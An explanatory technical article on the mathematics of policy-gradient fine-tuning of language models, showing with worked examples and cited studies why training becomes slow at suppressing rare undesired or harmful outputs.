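# Why policy-gradient training stops reducing rare undesired outputs of language models

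## How does policy-gradient training change what a language model says?

Policy-gradient training is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a second program scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers use these methods to make chatbots more helpful, to improve their mathematics and programming, and to stop them from producing abusive, dangerous or wrong text. This last use depends on the model producing bad outputs during training, so that the optimiser can make them less probable, and it works less well for outputs the model rarely produces.

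### The probability of a whole answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary can be large: Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Given a prompt and whatever text the model has produced so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, z. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

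probability of token k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

The probability of a complete output, or sequence, is therefore a product. For a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to y_m,

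π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_m|x, y₁, …, y_m₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Here, the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over outputs.

An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token, and hence every sequence, a positive probability. In this idealised picture, training can make an output extremely improbable but not impossible. Any particular long sequence, good or bad, is also improbable because its probability is the product of its token probabilities. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. An enormous number of different sequences can realise a harmful behaviour such as giving out instructions for a weapon, so the probability that matters is the sum over all of them.

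### Where the scores come from

The score of an output is its reward, r. For open-ended conversation it usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers fit to human comparisons. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite explanation and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. A human labeller picks the better one, and the developers fit the reward model so that it predicts such choices under the Bradley-Terry formula:

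probability that y₁ beats y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The formula uses only reward differences, so the comparisons don't fix a zero point. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

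A simple checking program, or grader, can replace the reward model for mathematics and code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical grader, which returns 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Training normally assigns either kind of score once, to the finished output. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating the whole output as a single action is therefore more natural than treating each token as one. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) takes the same view, describing the prompt as the situation and the output as the only action, after which the episode ends. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

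### One training step

By the time this stage begins, the model has already learned from a large body of text and usually from example answers as well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the loop that follows, which comes down to four operations:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. Sample one or more outputs from the current model.
3. Score each output with the reward model or grader.
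4. Change the model's parameters a little, according to the scores, and start again.

On-policy sampling means drawing the training outputs from the model being trained, so the model's own probabilities determine which outputs the grader scores.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions in the policy-gradient training of its mathematics model, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It sampled 64 outputs for each question and updated the model once after each round of sampling.

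### The REINFORCE gradient

The fourth operation needs a rule for turning scores into parameter changes. The basic one is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, and its derivation is short. Write θ for the model's parameters. Training tries to raise the average reward, which for one prompt is

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), summed over all outputs y

The gradient ∇J is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. The rewards don't depend on θ, only the probabilities do, so ∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x). The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, and so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this in:

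∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[r ∇log π(y|x)]

Here E means the average over outputs drawn from the policy. The method is practical because we can estimate this average from a sample of those outputs instead of summing over every possible output, which would be infeasible.

One may also subtract a number b from the reward without changing the result, provided that b doesn't depend on the output in question. The extra term is b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π, and since the probabilities always add up to 1, the gradient of their sum is zero. That gives the standard form:

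∇J = E[(r − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

In words, starting from the right:

- **∇log π(y|x)** is the direction that makes the output y more probable. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this direction is itself a sum of contributions from the individual tokens.
- **(r − b)** is how much better or worse than the reference level b the output scored. If it is positive, the update raises the probability of y; if it is negative, the update lowers it. Its size sets how hard the update pushes.
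- **E** averages these pushes over the outputs that the policy produces, each counted as often as the policy would produce it.

The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. The difference r − b is the advantage, which is negative for a worse-than-average output.

A fixed baseline b does not change the expected gradient, which is the average over every output the policy might produce, but it does change the update from each sampled output. Suppose four answers to a mathematics question receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If b = 0, the wrong answer has weight 0 and causes no update, so its probability falls only because the updates from the right answers raise theirs. If b = 0.75, the right answers have weight 0.25 each and the wrong answer has weight −0.75, so the wrong answer receives the strongest push. A good baseline reduces the variance of individual updates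 around their average.

The expected gradient therefore includes every possible output in proportion to its probability, but the actual update includes only the outputs that were sampled. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training, as a result, directly lowers the probability of a low-reward sequence only if it samples that sequence. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs gain probability or because a penalty on a similar sequence carries over.

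### RLOO, PPO and GRPO

Most current methods keep this formula but change how the advantage is estimated or how much one update can change the model. Several sample a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compare them with each other.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) sets the baseline for each output to the average reward of the other G − 1 outputs in its group. Excluding the output's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that output, as the derivation above requires. Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to language models and found that it beat PPO, then the standard choice, on their preference-learning tasks.

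*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which makes several updates from one batch of samples. To keep those updates from changing the model too much, PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Its baseline comes from a value model, another network that learns to predict the reward.

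*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping of the ratio but drops the value model, saving a good deal of memory. GRPO calculates an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the weights come out as follows (the GRPO row uses the standard deviation over the four rewards themselves, 0.43):

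| Rule | Each good output | The bad output |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Group average as baseline | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| RLOO | 0.33 | −1 |
| GRPO | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The RLOO weights are the group-average weights multiplied by G / (G − 1), which is 4/3 here. Lambert shows that this relation holds for any group, so the two rules differ only by a constant factor, and changing the size of the update step can compensate for it.

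### The KL penalty

A model that does nothing but chase reward may end up far from the fluent model it started as. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, optimising a reward model without any restraint makes the text less coherent, and Zhao and colleagues add the loss of diversity and the exploitation of errors in the reward model. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

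KL = E[log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))], averaged over outputs from the current policy

Training then maximises the average reward minus τ times this quantity. The coefficient τ, which most papers write as β, sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Lambert reports that many training programs for reasoning models switch the penalty off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics with a rule-based grader, leaves it out. One reason for the penalty is to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the grader. That reason is weaker with a rule-based grader, because a program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, though I would not call it impossible.

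### Undesired outputs, and why rare ones matter

A simple definition of "undesired" that a computer can apply is that an output is bad if its reward is below a set threshold. Zhao and colleagues use this as one of their options. The bad probability, p, is then the total probability that the policy gives to all bad outputs for a prompt. If a reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, that answer doesn't count towards p, and the reward doesn't push training to suppress it.

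A small p can still mean many bad outputs. Suppose that a model produces a bad output once in a million queries and that users send it a billion queries. The expected number of bad outputs is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000

The calculation uses one average p for all queries. But undesired outputs will cluster on certain prompts, and someone who deliberately looks for those prompts will get such outputs far more often than once in a million queries.

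Training samples far fewer outputs than that. One pass through *DeepSeekMath*'s 144,000 questions, with 64 outputs per question, produces about 9.2 million. At the same rate of one in a million, roughly nine of them would be bad.

### A model with two outcomes

Suppose, for simplicity, that a prompt has only two possible outputs, a good one with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. The reward gap, Δ, is the good output's reward minus the bad one's.

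Suppose the good output has reward R, and the bad output has probability p and reward R − Δ. The average reward is then R − pΔ. With that average as the baseline, the good output has advantage pΔ and the bad output has advantage −(1 − p)Δ. For p = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the advantages are 0.01 and −0.99, so training slightly reinforces the common good output each time it appears and strongly penalizes the rare bad output when it appears.

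Rare failures barely affect the average reward. With Δ = 1, cutting p from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the average reward by just under 0.001, but over a billion queries it reduces the expected number of bad outputs from a million to a thousand.

The policy in this model has two logits, and only their difference matters. That difference, the bad output's logit minus the good one's, equals the log-odds of the bad output:

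u = log(p / (1 − p))

When p is one half, u is 0. When p is one in a hundred, u is about −4.6, and when p is one in a million, u is about −13.8. Once p is small, each tenfold reduction in p lowers u by about 2.3. Updates act on the logits, so u is the natural scale for measuring their progress.

A real language model uses the same parameters for countless outputs and many prompts, so penalizing one output can affect other outputs and responses to other prompts. The two-outcome model leaves this out, but it keeps the feature that causes the difficulty: p is both the quantity that training is meant to reduce and the chance that a sample will contain the bad output.

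## What does one update do to a bad output, and where does its probability go?

When training penalises a bad output, the probability it loses moves to other outputs, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1. The penalty doesn't indicate which of the other outputs are good, so something other than the reward determines where the probability goes. This is easiest to see for a single token, if we pretend that training adjusts the logits directly rather than through the network's shared parameters.

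### One sampled token

Suppose that the model has sampled token k at some position in the text. The logarithm of its softmax probability is

log π_k = z_k − log(sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

The derivative of this with respect to z_k is 1 − π_k. With respect to any other logit z_j it is −π_j. REINFORCE multiplies both by the advantage A and by the step size η, so

change in z_k = ηA(1 − π_k)

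change in z_j = −ηAπ_j, for every other token j

These changes add up to zero. If A is negative, the sampled token's logit falls and the other logits rise by the same total amount, each in proportion to its token's current probability.

Take four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The model samples the last one, which is bad, and the update uses A = −1 and η = 1:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
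|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| Bad (sampled) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The bad token loses 79% of its probability in one step. The second and third tokens in the table also become less probable, even though their logits rise. The update multiplies the softmax denominator by 1.76, so a token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than log 1.76, or about 0.56. Only the leading token's logit rises that much. Its probability increases by 0.103, of which less than 0.008 comes from the bad token and the rest from the second and third tokens.

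A step size of 1 is far larger than those used in real training, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. With η = 0.1, the four probabilities become 0.712, 0.193, 0.086 and 0.0086. The pattern requires the alternatives to start with unequal probabilities. If the three other tokens had started at 0.33 each, they would all have gained the same amount.

The size of this single update hardly depends on how rare the bad token is. At a probability of 0.01 its logit falls by 0.99, and at one in a million it would fall by 0.999999. Rarity instead weakens training because the token is seldom sampled, as covered in the next section.

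The update multiplies the contribution of every token in a sequence by the same advantage. Most tokens in fluent text are predictable, and a token with probability 0.99 loses only 0.01 from its logit under a penalty of −1, so the penalty mostly affects improbable tokens. Suppose a harmful answer opens with an unlikely "Certainly" and continues with predictable tokens. The update makes "Certainly" much less likely, which suppresses every harmful answer that opens with it, including ones never sampled in training. It barely changes the probabilities of the later tokens, so the harmful continuation remains almost as likely as before once "Certainly" has appeared.

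### The squeeze

In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) state this uneven redistribution as a lemma and call it the squeeze effect, a name from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. When an update penalises one token, each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The most probable token therefore gets the largest increase, unless it is the one penalised.

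Penalising the leading token has the opposite effect. If the model in the example samples the 0.70 token and the update penalises it with A = −1, the probabilities become 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012. The distribution gets flatter, and the rare bad token becomes 16% more probable. So whether negative training flattens or sharpens the distribution depends on which token it penalises.

The squeeze mostly helps suppress rare bad outputs if the leading alternative is good, but it hinders suppression if that alternative is also bad. When many sequences express the same bad behaviour, a rarer one can lose its probability to the most common one. The penalised sequence then nearly disappears, while the total bad probability p barely changes or even rises.

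### Three routes to a lower probability

Besides the direct route of sampling a bad output and penalising it, there are the two indirect ones mentioned earlier.

Training may also lower a bad output's probability indirectly, by reinforcing other outputs. Suppose the model samples a good token with probability 0.70 and the update reinforces it with A = +1. The bad token's logit falls by only 0.01, but its probability falls from 0.010 to 0.0082 because the softmax denominator grows. If the update instead reinforces a good token with probability 0.20, the leading token drops from 0.70 to 0.393 and the bad token rises to 0.0112. Reinforcing a good token therefore lowers the bad token's probability only if the good token is already common enough.

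Training may also penalise outputs that resemble the bad one. This can't happen in a model where every logit moves separately, so it takes a slightly richer model to show it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use one in which each output y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features, and its logit is the inner product of those features with the parameters. Under the expected gradient, the logit of y then changes at the rate

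π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + sum over other outputs y′ of π(y′) A(y′) ⟨φ(y′), φ(y)⟩

The first term is direct suppression, and its factor π(y) makes it small for a rare output. In the second term, the inner product ⟨φ(y′), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar the features of two outputs are. Through this term, a common bad output can lower the logit of a rare bad output with similar features, and a common good output can raise it. How far suppression spreads this way in real networks is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

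### The baseline decides which samples matter

In the two-outcome model, give the good output a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0, and leave the baseline b open. When training samples the good output, the advantage is 1 − b. The good logit rises by η(1 − b)p and the bad logit falls by the same amount, so the log-odds u change by −2η(1 − b)p. When training samples the bad output, the advantage is −b and u changes by −2ηb(1 − p). Weighting each change by how often it happens gives

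from good samples: −2η(1 − b) p(1 − p)

from bad samples: −2ηb p(1 − p)

total: −2η p(1 − p)

The baseline b cancels out of the total expected change, as the derivation of REINFORCE showed, but b equals the share of that change that bad samples contribute. Without a baseline, sampled bad outputs cause no update, so the whole change comes from good samples. With the average reward as baseline, b = 1 − p, so bad samples contribute 99% of the change when p = 0.01.

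The table shows this for p = 0.01 and η = 1. In the last row, both rewards are 4 higher, but the gap between them is still 1.

| Rewards | Baseline | Change in u from a good sample | Change in u from a bad sample | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | −0.0200 | 0 | −0.0198 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.99 (average) | −0.0002 | −1.96 | −0.0198 | 0.195 |
| 5 and 4 | none | −0.10 | +7.92 | −0.0198 | 0.80 |

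In the last row, a sampled bad output becomes far *more* probable, because its reward of 4, though poor for this prompt, is positive and the update subtracts no baseline. Training then needs many good samples to reverse the increase. Reward models have no fixed zero point, so this could easily happen in practice without a baseline.

In the table, the average-reward baseline is about a hundred times noisier than no baseline, although people normally use it to reduce noise. This is an artefact of having only one good output. With several good outputs and no baseline, a reward of 1 reinforces at full strength whichever one is sampled. In the four-token example, sampling the 0.20 token more than doubles its probability, to 0.50, although the other good tokens would earn the same reward. Subtracting the average reward of 0.99 makes that push a hundred times smaller. Language models have a huge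 number of acceptable answers to most prompts, so this noise matters a great deal, and the average-reward baseline is a sensible choice. Its drawback is that nearly all learning about a rare bad output happens in a few large jumps.

With a baseline, an update can also reinforce a bad output if the others in the batch are worse. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that when developers subtract the mean from reward-model scores, the sign of an output's score can depend on the rest of the batch. They met an extreme case in their own experiment, which trained a model only on wrong answers, all with a reward of −1. The standard normalisation would have made every advantage zero, so they switched it off.

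### Training on wrong answers alone

That experiment is the clearest test of what penalties can do without reinforcement of good outputs. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A grader gave right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One run updated the model only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. They compared both with PPO and GRPO, which use all the answers.

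They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a right answer given many attempts, and it drops if training has narrowed the model's outputs too much. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

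| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as the full methods did, without the drop in pass@256 that came with training on right answers. The AIME results are weak evidence because the competition has 30 problems, and the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two of them. A hybrid method that kept the penalties at full strength and scaled the positive updates down to a tenth reached 76.6% accuracy and 96.7% pass@256 on MATH.

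Their explanation rests on the same token-level arithmetic as above. Penalties barely change the probabilities of tokens that the model already rates as near certain, so it keeps its grammar and routine steps. The freed probability goes to alternatives in proportion to the probabilities they already had, and in a strong mathematics model the likely alternatives are often right. Their formulas differ from the ones derived here only in differentiating π rather than log π, which multiplies every term by the probability of the sampled token. Alone, this would make the update from a sampled token of probability 0.01 a hundred times weaker, but the objective they list for the training runs divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, which cancels the extra factor at the first update from each batch.

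The third advantage the paper lists is that updates stop once the model stops making a mistake, which protects it from overfitting. This helps when training a mathematics model, but it is a problem for someone trying to eliminate a harmful output, because the updates stop once the output is too rare to sample, even if it is still too frequent to be safe.

The experiment did not directly test that regime. The untrained model got 37% of its MATH answers wrong, so every batch contained many wrong answers, and penalties cut the error rate to 24%. Zhu and colleagues did not try to reduce any particular error to one in a thousand. They also report that performance declines noticeably if training on wrong answers alone continues for hundreds of steps, a problem the hybrid did not have. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics to begin with.

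Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models and tasks and got less favorable results. They tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small Llama model. Training on wrong answers slowed the concentration of probability on the leading token but did not prevent it, which is consistent with the squeeze. On SynLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.1% of the puzzles on its first attempt. GRPO raised this to 34.0%, while the hybrid method lowered it to 0.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to strong penalties disrupting the early learning of useful patterns. The redistribution rule suggests a related reason. When a model is wrong 97% of the time, penalizing one wrong answer will mostly raise the probability of other wrong answers.

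Their own method penalises a bad token more strongly (by 5 or 10%) only when it is the leading candidate, where a penalty flattens the distribution. It also spreads some of the positive updates over the top few candidates. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the method raised GRPO's pass@1 from 41.7 to 43.4 and its pass@256 from 76.1 to 80.5. The extra penalty doesn't help against a *rare* bad token, which by definition isn't the leading candidate.

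### Outputs outside the batch

So far we have assumed that the bad output was sampled. Usually it isn't, so we also need to know what an update does to unsampled outputs. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for a single training step in which sampled correct tokens have reward R_c, sampled wrong tokens have R_w, and unsampled tokens have 0. S_R is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens, and it is positive when correct tokens dominate the sample. The logit of an unsampled token with probability π_j changes in proportion to −π_j S_R.

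Suppose that the tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09 are correct, with reward 1, that the token with probability 0.01 is wrong, with reward −1, and that the batch contains only the first two. Then S_R is 0.90. The update lowers the logit of the unsampled correct token by 0.081 and that of the unsampled wrong token by 0.009, both multiplied by the step size and divided by the number of samples. The correct token's logit falls nine times as much because that token is nine times as probable.

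The effect on unsampled tokens can therefore raise or lower the total probability of correct tokens. Liu and colleagues show that the change in this total has three parts. The parts from sampled correct tokens and sampled wrong tokens are never negative, but the part from unsampled tokens can be. That part depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens the batch missed. A token of probability π contributes π²(1 − π)^N to the sum on average, where N is the number of samples, so the sum shrinks as N grows. They propose sampling far more outputs per prompt.

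They tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose progress had stalled after 3,000 training steps. Continuing with 16 outputs per prompt raised its average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.02 in 134 hours, while using 512 outputs per prompt raised it to 62.85 in 123 hours. The gain is small, but it also appeared in programming and logic tasks.

More samples make much less difference for a rare bad token. Increasing the batch from 16 samples to 512 cuts the chance of missing a token of probability 0.01 from 85% to 0.6%, but for a token of probability one in a million, the chance only falls from 99.998% to 99.95%. The rare token's contribution to the sum is negligible either way because of the factor π², so the guarantee that correct probability grows is sound, but it does not imply that training has reduced the rare token's probability.

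Liu and colleagues also differentiate π rather than log π. With log π, and with the group's average reward as the baseline, an unsampled token's logit does not move, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and their pushes on that token cancel. Its probability changes only through the softmax denominator, which scales every unsampled token by the same factor. Suppose the 0.20 token is wrong, with reward 0, and a group of four contains the 0.70 token three times and the 0.20 token once. The advantages are 0.25 three times and −0.75. One averaged step with η = 1 reduces the unsampled correct token from 0.090 to 0.081 and the unsampled bad token from 0.0100 to 0.0090, a loss of a tenth for each. In this idealised setting, the update scales the probabilities of harmful and harmless unsampled outputs by the same factor, so any difference in how they change has to come from shared parameters.

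Shang and colleagues prove that, in their model, the problem persists even with exact gradients, which include every output, so sampling isn't the only cause. They compare two training runs that start from the same policy and whose rewards differ only on some set of outputs. For any chosen length of training, the two policies stay close together if that set is improbable enough at the start. A grader could thus score a sufficiently rare harmful output as excellent, and training would turn out almost the same. The starting probability below which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the result doesn't justify tolerating such errors over a very long run.

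### When the replacement is only somewhat better

Penalizing a bad output shifts its probability to outputs that are already likely, so its most likely replacement may be mediocre. In their main theorem, Shang and colleagues prove that training can then take arbitrarily long to move on to something better, even though later samples will show that the replacement is mediocre.

Their set-up has one best output, one mediocre output and several bad ones, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 in the simulations. In the simplest case, no two outputs share features, and each logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, π(y)A(y). Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 0.001, the mediocre one with 0.10, and the bad ones with the rest. The average reward is then about −0.82. The best output has the larger advantage, 1.82 against 1.62, but the mediocre output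 is a hundred times as probable, so its logit rises 89 times as fast. The mediocre output gains the probability that the bad outputs lose, and the best output's share shrinks.

By the time the mediocre output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output's advantage has fallen to about 0.2, and its probability is lower than it was at the start. Training has stalled because the best output's logit now rises at less than 0.0002 per unit of time, about 800 times slower than the mediocre output's logit rose at first. If the grader had given the mediocre output −1 as well, only the best output would have had a positive advantage, and the probability would have moved directly to it. The paper's title refers to this effect, in which the error of scoring a mediocre output too low can speed training up.

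By the theorem, the delay grows without limit as the best output's initial probability, π₀, goes to zero. Escaping from the mediocre output takes time at least on the order of π₀^(−14/13), while the direct path takes at most on the order of 1/π₀. The ratio of these bounds, which is the guaranteed slowdown, grows slowly. Constants aside, π₀ has to fall by a factor of 10¹³ for it to increase tenfold. The actual slowdown may be larger, since the theorem gives only a lower limit.

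The theory assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, so Shang and colleagues also trained a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. Each answer had to satisfy two formal constraints, such as starting with a verb. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, rewarding each with 0.5 could lead it to learn the easy one and neglect the hard one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could lead it to learn both. In some runs, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial rewards, and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

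Suppose a model is asked for dangerous instructions, and full instructions score −1, an answer that sounds like a refusal but gives away a few steps scores 0.8, and a clean refusal scores 1. If the model starts out giving mostly full instructions and hardly any clean refusals, training may quickly replace the full instructions with partial leaks and then stall. Moving from full instructions to partial leaks raises the reward by 1.8, while moving from partial leaks to clean refusals raises it by only 0.2, so even at equal probabilities the second push is nine times weaker. At that point, the bad probability p is almost 0 if the threshold for "bad" is 0, but still close to 1 if the threshold is 0.9.

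Similarity between the outputs can reduce or worsen this problem. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and the best output share features, raising the probability of one helps to raise the other, and training need not stall. If their features point in opposite directions, training may never reach the best output. In this example, a leaky refusal shares much of its wording with a clean one, which is some reason for optimism. The outcome is also better when the bad output is rare from the start and the most likely answer is a clean refusal, because the little probability that a penalty frees then goes mostly to the clean refusal. If the most likely answer is a leaky refusal, the same penalty makes the leak more likely.

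## Why does the training signal fade as a bad output becomes rare?

In the two-outcome model, any probability the bad output loses goes to the good one, so the problem of mediocre replacements doesn't arise. Suppression still slows as the bad output becomes rarer, because the expected gradient weights each output by its probability. For the bad output, that weight is p, which training is reducing.

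### The rate at which the log-odds fall

Multiplying each output's probability by its advantage gives the expected gradient on its logit:

gradient on the bad logit: p × (−(1 − p)Δ) = −Δp(1 − p)

gradient on the good logit: (1 − p) × pΔ = +Δp(1 − p)

Let s stand for training time, meaning the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives the rate at which the log-odds u change:

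du/ds = −2Δp(1 − p)

A small change in u changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives an equation for p alone:

dp/ds = −2Δp²(1 − p)²

When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1, and p falls at a rate of about 2Δp². One factor of p comes from the softmax, because a fixed drop in the log-odds removes a fixed fraction of a small p, so a smaller p loses less. With that factor alone, p would fall exponentially, and every tenfold reduction would take equally long. The other factor comes from weighting outputs by their probability, which makes the log-odds themselves fall more slowly as p shrinks.

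The result is simplest in terms of 1/p, the average number of draws per bad output. Its rate of change is −(dp/ds)/p², so for small p

d(1/p)/ds ≈ 2Δ, and hence 1/p ≈ 1/p₀ + 2Δs

where p₀ is the bad probability at the start. With Δ = 1, going from one bad output in 100 to one in 1,000 means adding 900 to 1/p, which takes about 450 units of training time. Going on to one in 10,000 means adding another 9,000, which takes about 4,500 units.

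### What a tenfold reduction costs

The table shows how much training each successive reduction takes when Δ = 1, calculated from the exact solution of the equation for u. The last two columns assume a step size of 0.01 and one sampled output per step.

| Reduction in p | Training time | Outputs drawn | Bad outputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 47 | 4,700 | 125 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 452 | 45,000 | 116 |
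| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,502 | 450,000 | 115 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,002 | 4.5 million | 115 |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 450,002 | 45 million | 115 |

The last column hardly changes because the effect of a single penalty hardly depends on p. Each sampled bad output lowers u by 2ηΔ(1 − p)², which is about 0.02 here. A tenfold reduction in p requires u to fall by 2.3, which takes about 115 sampled bad outputs. The extra samples are needed only to find bad outputs to penalise.

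A larger reward gap or step size shortens the time in every row by the same factor, so each row still takes ten times as long as the one above it. Larger batches don't change this ratio. If each step averages the updates from B outputs, the training time stays the same and the number of draws grows B-fold, unless the developers raise the step size to match.

When an output is already rare, its final probability depends heavily on its starting probability. The 452 units that take one prompt from 1% to 0.1% add about 900 to 1/p on every prompt. If another prompt starts at one in a million, its 1/p goes from 1,000,000 to about 1,000,900, and p falls by 0.09%. When an output starts out common, its final probability depends almost entirely on the length of the run. After 45,000 units, a prompt that began at 50% and one that began at 1% have both reached about 0.0011%.

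That 0.09% is an average over many possible runs. In 45,000 draws, with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output each, the expected number of bad outputs is 0.045. About 96% of such runs would contain no bad output and leave p almost unchanged. Most of the others would contain one, and its penalty would cut p by 2%.

This analysis assumes one prompt, one bad sequence and logits that change independently. Group normalisation and KL penalties change the formula, as the next section shows. A behaviour that many different sequences can produce needs a separate analysis.

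### The same law with many outputs

The slow decay also occurs in models with more than two outcomes. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analysed a policy with any finite number of outputs, one logit for each, and rewards between 0 and 1, assuming exact gradients. They measured progress by the shortfall, which is the best available reward minus the policy's average reward. In the two-outcome model the shortfall is pΔ.

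They proved that after t steps the shortfall is at most a constant divided by t. They also proved that for large t and step sizes up to 1, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best output and the second best. So 1/t is the true rate, apart from the constant. The two-outcome model agrees with both bounds, since its shortfall after many steps is about 1/(2ηt).

The lower bound follows because the length of the gradient is at most √2/Δ times the shortfall, so the gradient shrinks as the policy improves. A small gradient step raises the average reward by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient, so the improvement per step is at most proportional to the square of the shortfall. A quantity that loses an amount proportional to its own square at every step falls as 1/t, as in the equation dp/ds ≈ −2Δp².

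The theorem uses exact gradients, so bad luck in sampling can't explain why the signal fades. Even if a developer could score every possible output at every step, the average would still weight the bad output by its probability p, and suppression would still follow the 1/t law. Sampling more outputs per step brings the actual update closer to the expected gradient but doesn't make that gradient larger.

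The same paper shows that adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probability is, makes convergence exponential. But the resulting policy balances reward against entropy, so it keeps some probability on every output, including the bad ones.

### Sampled updates and the guarantee of exploration

Actual training relies on sampling, and for a long time theorists could guarantee convergence only if the step size shrank during training. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement for an algorithm that draws one output per step and observes a noisy reward. With a small enough constant step size, the policy converges to the best output, and the expected shortfall in reward falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

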